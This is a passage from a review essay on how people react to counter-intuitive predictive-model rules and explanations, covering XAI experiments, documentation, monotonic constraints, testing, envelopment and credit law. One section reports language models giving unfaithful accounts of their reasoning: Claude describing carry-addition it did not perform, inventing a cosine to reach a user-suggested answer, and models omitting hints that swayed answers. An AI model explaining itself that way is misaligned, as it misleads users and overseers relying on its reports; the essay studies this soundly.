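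The changes were selective, however. In di Prisco and Dello Russo's summary, people tend to take information only from explanations that agree with what they already believe. Suppose an estate agent thinks that balconies matter a lot and that the floor hardly matters. In the explanation for one flat, the balcony adds 20,000 euros to the predicted price and being on the ground floor takes off 30,000. She may become surer about balconies and ignore the figure for the floor, even though that is the one she could have learned from. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a similar confirmation bias in a field experiment. People read the listed features as causes and drew on their earlier beliefs about causation, which affected their confidence in the predictions.

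This counts against the idea that people will get used to a counter-intuitive rule if an organisation keeps explaining it, because they may see the explanation dozens of times and learn mostly from the parts they already agreed with.

People also read things into an explanation that it does not contain. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who looked at explanations of an AI model's decisions about raising credit card limits. The participants understood what the explanations showed, but when the researchers asked about something the explanations did not show, they often failed to notice and answered from their own assumptions. One kind of explanation was a curve showing how the prediction would change if a single feature changed. Some participants took the curve's shape as a measure of the feature's importance relative to others, which a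 single curve cannot show. A loan applicant would make a similar mistake if she took a letter citing her length of residence as advice to stay at her address.

Extra explanations from a dashboard or a chatbot did not reliably correct these mistakes. People did better when the system identified what the first explanation could not show and then supplied the missing information. In an online study with 316 participants, this made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that the explanation did not support.

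Xuan and colleagues studied misunderstandings of the model, but the participants' habit of filling gaps in the explanation could be worse with a counter-intuitive rule. If people supply their own reason for the rule as easily as the participants filled the other gaps, they will believe that the reason came from the explanation.

### When people reject a surprising result and when they accept it

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so nobody can simply add them up. They do suggest some conditions that make one reaction more likely:

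| Condition | Usual reaction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People are confident in their own answer | Reject | Puzzle solvers whose method had worked; hospital staff, with the direction of cause unclear |
| Their own method has just failed | Accept more often, usually without understanding | Puzzle solvers who heard that they were wrong |
| They can read the model and know the work well | Reject | Allocators at Tapestry |
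| They can read the model but have little experience | Miss large mistakes | People estimating flat prices in New York |
| They know that they lack information | Accept | People estimating house prices with some facts hidden |
| The advice feels like a loss | Reject | Students setting a rental price |

A person who disagrees with a model has to decide whether she or the model is more likely to be right. She trusts her own judgment less after a recent failure, and she trusts the model more if colleagues she respects approve of it. A readable formula can raise or lower her trust in the model. She can find something to object to in the formula if she knows the work, but otherwise it may just look reasonable or take up her attention.

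This account explains why readability seemed to cause rejection at Tapestry but not among people estimating flat prices, but it could explain almost any result after the fact. If the allocators had accepted the simple formula, one could say that reading it had raised their opinion of it. To test the account, researchers would have to ask people to rate their own reliability and the model's before seeing the explanation, then check whether those ratings predict how people respond to the model. They would also need to give experts and novices the same task, since no experiment here compares the two directly.

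The account also treats a strange rule as one more thing that lowers a person's opinion of a model. Selbst and Barocas instead describe someone who reads a rule and has no idea whether it should lower her opinion. Hardly any of these experiments put people in that position. Di Prisco and Dello Russo varied the surprise but offered no explanation. Jenkin and colleagues let people choose whether to see an explanation, and those who ask for one may differ from those who don't.

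### An experiment that would separate surprise from explanation

Researchers would need to vary how surprising a model's rule is separately from how surprising its results are, because an unsurprising rule can produce a surprising result, as happened at Tapestry. This is hard to do because a model with a stranger rule will normally give different recommendations, so people might be reacting to the recommendations rather than the rule.

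Researchers can avoid this by using models that are equally accurate but rank features differently. The bookkeeping-software company, for example, could use either logins alone ($L$) or the strange formula $3L-2M$, which counts extra minutes against a shop. Researchers could give three groups of staff the same recommendation and show one group no formula, one the familiar formula and one the strange formula. Both explanations would be true of a real model.

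Each person would first make a prediction and say how sure she was. She would then see a recommendation either close to her prediction or far from it, and give a final answer. The invented percentages below show how often people might switch to the model's answer.

| | Recommendation close to the person's own | Recommendation far from the person's own |
|---|---|---|
| No rule shown | 80% | 40% |
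| Familiar rule shown | 80% | 55% |
| Strange rule shown | 80% | 25% |

In this example, the familiar rule raises acceptance above 40% and the strange one lowers it, so the strangeness itself would be an obstacle. If acceptance also reached 55% with the strange rule, people would apparently accept any rule they could read.

With one decision per person, the researchers would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25%, and nearly 1,500 per group to detect a fall to 35%. They should recruit people who do this kind of work, because someone who has never dealt with customers may not be surprised by the strange formula. They could also include some cases known to be hard, so that people experience real failures rather than invented ones.

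The experiment would still not show whether people distrust strange rules at the right times. To test that, researchers would need to include a strange rule that keeps working, such as subtracting seasonal traffic from usage, and one that fails when people act on it, such as counting asthma as a good sign, and see whether people overrule the second more often. The puzzle solvers accepted odd answers that had a pattern about as often as odd answers that had none, but they had no rule to look at. People who can see the rule might do better.

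## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Someone who reads the formula $3L-2M$ can see that it is strange and ask about it. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can write an explanation of its own answer in ordinary prose. The explanation may sound familiar even if the computation that produced the answer is strange, and then the reader sees no reason to ask about that computation.

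Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess the applicant who has lived at her address for 14 months. The model recommends refusing her and writes that debts of 9,000 dollars are high for someone who earns 3,200 a month. A loan officer would probably agree at once. If the recommendation depended instead on how long she had lived at her address, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and the officer would not learn that there was an odd residence rule to investigate.

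### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

The clearest known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. They found that the model uses parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. A component that responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another component for sums near 92. A separate path handles only the last digits, and in it a component for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

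The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same components as before, so it had not switched to the method it described.

The reply is partly right, because both methods use a memorised answer to 6 + 9. But in the traced computation, the model used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, the explanation sounds familiar because it describes how people add.

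This case is harmless because the answer is correct and anyone can check it, but another example from the study is more worrying. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to reach them. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it described, and a misleading suggestion did not change the result.

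If a manager mentions which candidate she prefers before asking a language model for an assessment, the model might likewise give reasons that lead to her candidate, and she could not tell from the text that this had happened. The study did not test this situation.

### What the researchers' tools could establish

Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in a substitute model, which they trained to approximate Claude's internal activity using 30 million components that are easier to label. They mapped which components influenced which, and grouped and labelled the important ones by hand. Such a trace is a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

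In one test, Claude had to fill in the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The correct year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36, and the trace showed that the component for 6 + 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the component is labelled correctly.

It is harder to show that the model does nothing else. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, it captured a small fraction of what the model does. The part they could not see might include a carrying procedure, although they could account for the answer without one.

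Other models may add differently. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several open models. In one example, a model was adding 347 and 231. The researchers replaced the activity of its units group with activity from a sum ending in 3, and the model answered 573 instead of 578. Handling each digit separately looks more like the schoolbook method, but the main experiments left out sums that require carrying.

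Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used a simple statistical test to read the carried digit in addition problems from the internal activity of a model called Olmo 3. But when Dalton altered that activity to add or remove a carry, the answer rarely changed as it should have. One technique produced the right change in 12.5% of 64 cases in the fully trained model, and another never did. Dalton doubts whether the addition mechanisms that researchers have found are unique, or faithful to what the models do.

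Two models can give the same explanation for a sum, such as "I carried the 1", and it may be more accurate for one than for the other. Specialists with full access to a model have trouble checking this even for simple sums. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot check, because it does not have that access.

### Whether the stated reasons mention what changed the answer

Researchers can test a model's explanation by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every question once without hints and again with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a text hint, and Young checked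 whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate also depended on the hint. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those from the professor, and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

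People who use these models often see only the final answer. A cruder keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. But the instructions told the models to choose an option, not to report what had influenced them, so an answer that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily a false explanation.

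These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. According to Young, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. It seems safe to conclude that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but not that they do so at any particular rate.

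Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful, because any short account of a huge computation has to omit most of it. They took reasoning texts that failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. When they let the models try again, one small model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data tags.

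Their distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the loan officer much, because she reads one explanation, not 16. An explanation that mentions the applicant's debts but not her 14 months may contain no false statement, yet it leaves out what the officer would have questioned. A text can also contribute to an answer without being an honest account of it, as a made-up cosine does.

### Whether an explanation helps people predict the next answer

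Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests will become less useful as better models stop falling for the hints. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model predicts whether an employee will leave her company and explains why. An observer then guesses what the same model will predict for a slightly different employee, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the benefit is

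$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raises observers' accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of their errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including cases about heart disease, income and employees, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

This is evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' behaviour, but much of the benefit does not depend on a model having special access to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and those from unrelated models removed 31.7%. An unrelated model given only the case and the answer can apparently predict most of what a model would write about itself.

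Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which the principle cannot explain. Many people would find the principle reasonable but be disturbed by a rule that favours women, and they would see signs of such a rule only if they compared the two cases.

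The observers in these tests were other language models. Hong and Roth ran a similar test with human users in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### What written reasons do to readers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults each answer eight difficult factual questions with advice from a fictional language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of reasons written by ChatGPT, links to sources, both or neither. The figures below are for answers without links.

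| | Answer only | Answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Participants could not tell good justifications from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justifications 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

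The experiment is relevant to surprising results because the correct answers were usually the ones people did not expect. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had picked the right one. Reasons therefore helped people accept correct answers they did not expect, but also made them slightly more likely to accept wrong answers that they did. The experiment had few, if any, answers that were both surprising and wrong, as the asthma rule would be if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

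Overall, the model's reasons raised participants' accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, when half of its answers were wrong. If the model had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have risen from about 63% to 72%. An organisation with a very accurate model might reasonably accept the extra mistakes, provided they do little harm.

Participants did notice some bad explanations. They agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% for answers without explanations,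 even though most participants never clicked a link.

### When it matters how the model reached its answer

A reader can often judge a reason without knowing whether it produced the answer. The schoolbook method proves that 36 + 59 is 95, however Claude calculated it. Anyone can divide 213 by 430 and see that Brazil has about half of the continent's people. Kim and colleagues distinguish reasons that support an answer from an account of how the model reached it, and for questions like these the supporting reasons are enough. But in an earlier part of their study, many of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step working in its mathematical answers, but the addition study shows that the impression can be wrong.

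Reasons for a prediction about a person rarely settle the question in this way. The loan officer can confirm that the applicant owes 9,000 dollars, but many people with such debts repay their loans. The officer also has to deal with the next applicant, and this applicant may want to know what to change. If she pays off her debts because of the explanation, but the model was actually responding to her 14 months, the model may recommend refusing her again.

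The officer can question a language model, but not a bar chart. But if she asks whether a shorter stay would have changed the recommendation, the reply is only more text from the same model. A better test would be to change 14 months to one month in the application and resubmit it several times, because these models can give different answers to the same input. If the recommendation consistently changes, length of residence matters, regardless of the explanation. However, she has to think of residence first, and a sensible paragraph about debt gives her no reason to. The fall in follow-up questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people wouldn't investigate further, although its participants never got replies to the questions they wrote.

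There is little evidence from organisations. The field studies of predictive models mostly predate the use of language models in offices, and these newer tests rely on exam questions, standard datasets and trivia. None of them follows employees who read a model's explanations every day and later find out which of its recommendations were wrong. Such employees might learn to distrust fluent explanations, or they might get used to them and check less.

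## Attempts to make counter-intuitive models usable

The bank can read its residence rule, but its loan officers cannot say why 14 months at an address should be worse than one month. They must still decide whether to look for another justification, forbid the rule, test it, limit the damage it can do, or try to learn whatever the model has found. Researchers have proposed versions of all five, but most of these help more with models that are too complex to follow than with rules that people can read but cannot make sense of.

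### Recording how developers built the model

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers keep a record of their choices, so that other people can judge a rule when intuition doesn't help. The record would cover the organisation's goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, how staff use its outputs, and which options the developers rejected and why. For example, a lender that wants to minimise defaults will train its model to predict something different from a lender that wants to maximise profit. One lender might refuse everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, while a credit union sends anyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. Nobody could learn about these choices by inspecting the model. Selbst has suggested modelling such a document on the environmental impact statements that US federal law introduced in 1970.

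Selbst and Barocas's main example is an imaginary lender whose model uses social media data. It predicts defaults well but rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants, who sue. When their lawyer asks the engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, she can only reply that there is a connection in the data. If the law accepted only intuitive relationships, the lender would lose. But the records of how her team built the model might show that they had trained it with and without the social media data, and that the racial disparity was smaller with the data. This would be a good reason to use the data even though nobody knows why they predict default. The records might instead show that more intuitive features would have worked as well but cost too much to measure. That is a weaker defence, and they think a court would have to weigh it case by case.

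The example assumes that lenders can be liable for disparities they did not intend. In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this liability from its credit regulation. Without this liability, applicants would find it harder to get a court to look at such records.

Documentation helps explain strange rules because it can contain facts that no description of the model includes. If the bank's developers had noted that a blank residence field counts as zero months, a loan officer could quickly have explained the rule. But documentation mostly shows whether the developers acted reasonably, not whether the rule is true. A full account of the pneumonia researchers' modelling choices, for example, could still have left out how hospitals treat people with asthma.

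Selbst and Barocas expect documentation to considerably reduce the number of cases that nobody can evaluate. They base this on the hypothetical lawsuit, and nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by showing reviewers a set of strange rules, some of them known artefacts, and checking whether reviewers given the development records pick out the artefacts better than those without them. The records should come from real projects, since developers who know that a hostile lawyer may read their notes will probably write less in them. Selbst and Barocas also accept that some models will "both defy intuition and resist normative clarity" whatever the developers write down.

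### Restricting what the model can learn

A bank can also prevent strange rules during training. Many training programs let developers require that a prediction move in only one direction as a feature increases. A program that builds decision trees, for example, then rejects any split that would rate people with longer stays as riskier than people with shorter ones.

Suppose the bank's records contain equal numbers of borrowers in four groups, and the bank requires that a longer stay never raise the predicted risk.

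| Time at address | Share who defaulted | Best prediction under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 6% | 13% |
| 6 to 17 months | 15% | 13% |
| 18 to 41 months | 18% | 13% |
| 42 months or more | 5% | 5% |

The best model the constraint allows treats the first three groups as one. If the bank lends to anyone with a predicted default rate below 10%, it will now refuse the newcomers, whom it would have accepted without the constraint. This protects the bank if the newcomers' low default rate merely reflects its old lending policy. But if newcomers really are safer, the bank is turning away good customers.

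Such constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. In 2025 Petr Koklev compared credit models with and without them on five public datasets. The constraints reduced the AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%. The reduction was typically below 0.2% on large datasets, and it was greatest on small datasets where the constraints covered many features.

These figures are reassuring, but they are hard to interpret for strange rules. Removing the asthma rule, for example, would count as a loss even though it would make patients safer. The average loss can also be small when the loss for a small group, such as newcomers, is large. And some models, such as the bookkeeping-software company's, need their strange rule.

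A directional constraint also requires developers to know which way a feature should affect the prediction. Loan officers can say that more debt should not make someone a better risk, but doctors cannot say whether skin cancer should raise or lower the predicted risk from pneumonia. Directional constraints therefore work only for rules that contradict an existing intuition. If people have no intuition about a feature, the developers would have to drop it. Selbst and Barocas point out that a hiring model can be clearly related to job performance, because it predicts performance well, even if none of its features is clearly related to performance on its own. They also warn that banning unfamiliar features could preserve a disparity that one of those features would have reduced.

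A broader restriction is to use only models that people can read. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because the reasons they give may not be the ones behind the decision. They imagine a law school that divides an applicant's admission-test score by 100, adds half the grade average, and admits anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. A student with a test score of 175 and an average of 3.8 gets 3.65 and is admitted. A student with a perfect average of 4.0 can work out that they need a test score above 150. Babic and Cohen would make such readable models the default and allow a black box where there is evidence that it suits the task better.

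Some advocates of interpretable models don't think such models are always less accurate. They cite Cynthia Rudin's example of a three-rule model that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, as accurately as COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool. For decisions such as who gets a donated kidney, they would accept a somewhat less accurate model so that patients could see whether their age, income or religion had affected the decision.

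Babic and Cohen's standard is a good remedy for inscrutability, but it does much less for strange rules, because the old credit scorecard would have met it. An applicant could have read the scorecard, worked out her score and planned to move house every five months to raise it.

### Testing the model instead of explaining it

An organisation might not need to understand a rule if it can check that the rule works. This idea was behind the "explicit verification" that Martin offered AutoServe. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Cohen and two colleagues urged health regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness instead of explanations, and to consider putting more AI products through clinical trials. One advantage of this approach is that a pilot test measures results in the same way whether the rule is hidden or merely baffling.

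In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues on philosophical grounds for relying less on explanations. An explanation of a refused loan helps only if the reader knows which reasons are acceptable. But if people already know those reasons, programmers can write them into an ordinary program, and nobody needs machine learning.

The second step seems wrong. A bank may know that debt and income are acceptable reasons but still need to train a model to find out how much each should count and how they interact. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. But the first step is right about strange rules, because the reader has nothing to compare them with. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell whether this was a good reason, so they should treat it as a hypothesis and test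 whether that eye colour really goes with the disease. If it does, they have learned a medical fact that they can use without the model.

Robbins thinks some decisions need no explanation, and that organisations should judge models for these by how well they perform. For example, when software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the customer can confirm whether she made it. Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest was about 30 seconds faster than human operators and 93% accurate, compared with their 73%. It would be wrong to switch it off because nobody could say which sounds it was responding to.

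However, Robbins underestimates the risks in some of these examples. He concedes in a footnote that operators might start to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the emergency software reports one. Yet he argues that the software cannot cause harm, because the operator would have missed the same cases without it. Similarly, he says a program that labels a mole malignant leads only to a biopsy, but the patient may go home with cancer if it wrongly labels a mole harmless.

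Average accuracy can also hide failures. Robbins acknowledges that the mole classifier did worse on dark skin. If 95 of every 100 patients have light skin, and the classifier is right for 94% of them but only 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 92%. A hospital that looked only at this figure would not notice the problem.

Rules about loans are harder to verify than rules about card payments. Robbins would keep machine learning out of loan refusals, because he thinks such decisions require an explanation. A bank that disagreed could run a trial to test whether applicants with 14 months at their address default more often than otherwise similar newcomers. If the default rates were 24% and 15%, the bank would need to lend to about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 72 of those with 14 months would default, and the bank would have to wait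 years for the loans to run their course. By then landlords might have changed how they check tenants, and the rule might no longer hold.

Without such a trial, the bank would learn nothing about the people it refuses. The hospital is worse off because its treatment changes the outcome and it cannot withhold treatment as a test. Testing therefore works best where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm, but organisations in that position have less need to understand their models.

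### Limiting what the model may do

The area a robot arm can reach is called its work envelope, and factories fence it off because the arm cannot distinguish a person from a car door. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to models whose workings nobody can follow. Robbins had suggested that an organisation could use such models safely if it controlled the situations they operate in, their training data, their inputs, their permitted outputs and their purposes. Asatiani and colleagues found the first four kinds of control in eight projects at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency of about 700 people that registers companies and checks their accounts.

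One of the agency's models checked whether documents had a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The agency then added a filter that lets through only images of paper documents. It also decided against models that keep learning from new data on their own. Data scientists and case workers, the staff who know the field, review the models together and retrain them when necessary. Case workers can adjust the threshold at which some models raise an alarm, or mute a model whose output they find useless.

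The final limit is that a case worker verifies what the model suggests. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can say that she looked and found no signature. The agency doesn't have to explain how a neural network spotted this first, so the network's inscrutability doesn't matter here.

The signature model is an easy case, though, because anyone can check its answer by looking. Another of the eight projects dealt with bankruptcy, and nobody can tell by looking at a company whether it will fail next year. If a model flags a company for a reason that makes no sense to the case worker, the fence doesn't help her decide whether to trust the model or ignore it.

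Daniel, a case worker, described a disagreement over what a model should find. Some departments wanted more cases like those they had already seen, while his team wanted the model to point to areas they had not thought of. Years earlier many bakeries had committed fraud, but the same operators had since moved on to flowers or computers, so it no longer made sense to look for bakeries. A rule that staff must confirm each result suits departments looking for familiar cases, but it could filter out the most useful results for Daniel's team if staff dismiss whatever they cannot explain.

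Human checking can also hide the model's influence. A team leader said the agency was legally required to present only the human's decision in court, but his team also wanted to be able to explain the model's part. An agency that did only the legal minimum might end up like the Dutch police station, where officers gave their own reasons for predictions they could not explain.

Asatiani and colleagues show convincingly that an organisation can work this way, but they report no error rates from before and after, so their study doesn't establish how many mistakes it prevents. Their evidence comes from staff interviews, internal documents and the field notes of a co-author whose doctorate the agency partly funded, and they did not study long-term effects. They also advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before setting limits around a black-box one.

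### Finding the reason with the people who know the field

The Danish agency mostly adapted its procedures to the models. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025), people also changed their beliefs about the world. The paper covers an Australian tax office that wanted to predict who would fail to pay land tax, an Australian hospital that wanted to detect sepsis in its waiting room, and an American conglomerate that used a model to check contractors' safety documents. It identifies three mechanisms for closing the gaps between data scientists, domain experts, the model and reality.

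The first approach is to develop a shared understanding. Tax staff explained each stage of debt collection to the data scientists, who explained what a 90% probability meant and why it was not enough on its own to justify sending letters. The hospital's data scientists introduced unfamiliar variables slowly to avoid overwhelming clinicians before they trusted the model. However, clinicians may then learn to trust the model based on its familiar parts and extend that trust to parts they have never had reason to believe.

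The second mechanism, discovering new knowledge about the field, bears most directly on counter-intuitive results. The tax model showed that people who had once been on interest-free payment plans tended to miss later deadlines for no apparent reason. When the data scientists and tax officers looked at these customers' histories, they concluded that many customers thought they were still on the plan. Some people under 35 had ignored a series of letters, apparently because they had moved and not updated their address. At the conglomerate, the expert who had written the criteria for safety documents compared her judgements with the model's in a blind test. She disputed one result, reread the passage and found she had made a mistake.

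The third mechanism is to change how people work. The tax office began contacting people under 35 by email, and more of them paid on time. The conglomerate's reviewers adopted a standard procedure for reading documents, and their screens showed which words had led to the model's result. The reviewers could also reject the result, and the data scientists used these corrections to retrain the model.

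In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the surprises in these projects were "unintuitive" rather than "nonintuitive". Someone who knew the data and someone who knew the customers found an explanation together, so the experts did not have to accept a rule they couldn't explain. This seems the most promising way to deal with a strange rule, and the bank could try it now by asking its clerks how they fill in the residence field. However, it works only when the rule has a reason that people can find, and they may stop at the first plausible one. The tax office's success with email supports its explanation about old addresses, but the paper gives no figures or comparison group, and younger people might simply prefer email.

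Retraining a model on experts' corrections is also risky if the experts have learned from the model. Their corrections will increasingly agree with it, and the experts and the model could converge on the same error. The organisation could then mistake the rising rate of agreement for progress.

The evidence comes mainly from 15 interviews with 11 people, most of whom built or managed the systems. None of the four people interviewed about the hospital was a triage nurse, so the account of what nurses learned about sepsis is second-hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say the long-term results are unknown, and the hospital had completed only a pilot.

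### Teaching people what the model has learned

If a model has learned a concept that has no name, talking to colleagues may not be enough to understand it. In 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach people such a concept directly. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen lines, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. Most candidates are useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions involving that concept after training on examples of it. They also checked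 that the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, to avoid teaching grandmasters something they already knew.

Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

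Showing grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to chess puzzles is the only remedy here that tries to change what experts find intuitive. It aims for more than players gained from move 37, which they admired afterwards without necessarily being able to find the next such move themselves. But only four grandmasters took part, and each solved about a dozen puzzles per round, so an improvement of 6 points amounts to about one puzzle. No comparison group practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle or from luck.

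A larger trial could settle that, but it is harder to see how the method would carry over to a bank. The researchers had good reason to believe that AlphaZero's ideas were sound, because it beats the best human players. Nobody has comparable evidence that the residence rule is sound. The filters would not provide it either, since a weaker model can learn an artefact from a stronger one, and an artefact may well be absent from human thinking. If someone had used this method to teach doctors what the pneumonia models had learned, the doctors might have come to feel that asthma patients were safe.

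### What the law requires a lender to explain

Organisations have legal duties whether or not they adopt any of these remedies. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that American credit law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dealt almost entirely with inscrutability, and this still seems right.

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, even when those reasons seem odd. If a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Under the official commentary on the regulation, for example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if its relevance to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant.

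This rule covered strange reasons decades before neural networks became a concern. It requires lenders to state such reasons honestly but not to justify them. This has some value, because a lender can't lawfully give a more respectable reason about debt if the decision was based on the residence rule. But the applicant still receives a reason she can't evaluate.

European law requires more detail. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that means. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

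The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

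This is an improvement for someone facing a black box. The kind of explanation the court suggested is close to a counterfactual, though, and the bank already has one about the applicant's length of residence. It is intelligible and true, and might satisfy the court, but the applicant still wouldn't know why a recent move should make her a better risk. The ruling is about how the lender reached its result, which a lender can explain without showing that the rule it used makes sense.

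A loan applicant may have a better chance of successfully challenging a decision if she stops trying to understand the model's rule. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend stronger kinds of evidence, such as proof that the lender has a fact wrong, and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. She could win on that ground without understanding the rule any better.

Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing, is the European duty that comes closest to addressing the second difficulty. Selbst and Barocas see these assessments as a form of the documentation they propose. A thorough assessment might record that the bank's clerks leave the residence field blank for old, reliable customers. But the assessments are private, and the law only encourages organisations to publish summaries, so the applicant would probably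 never read that record.
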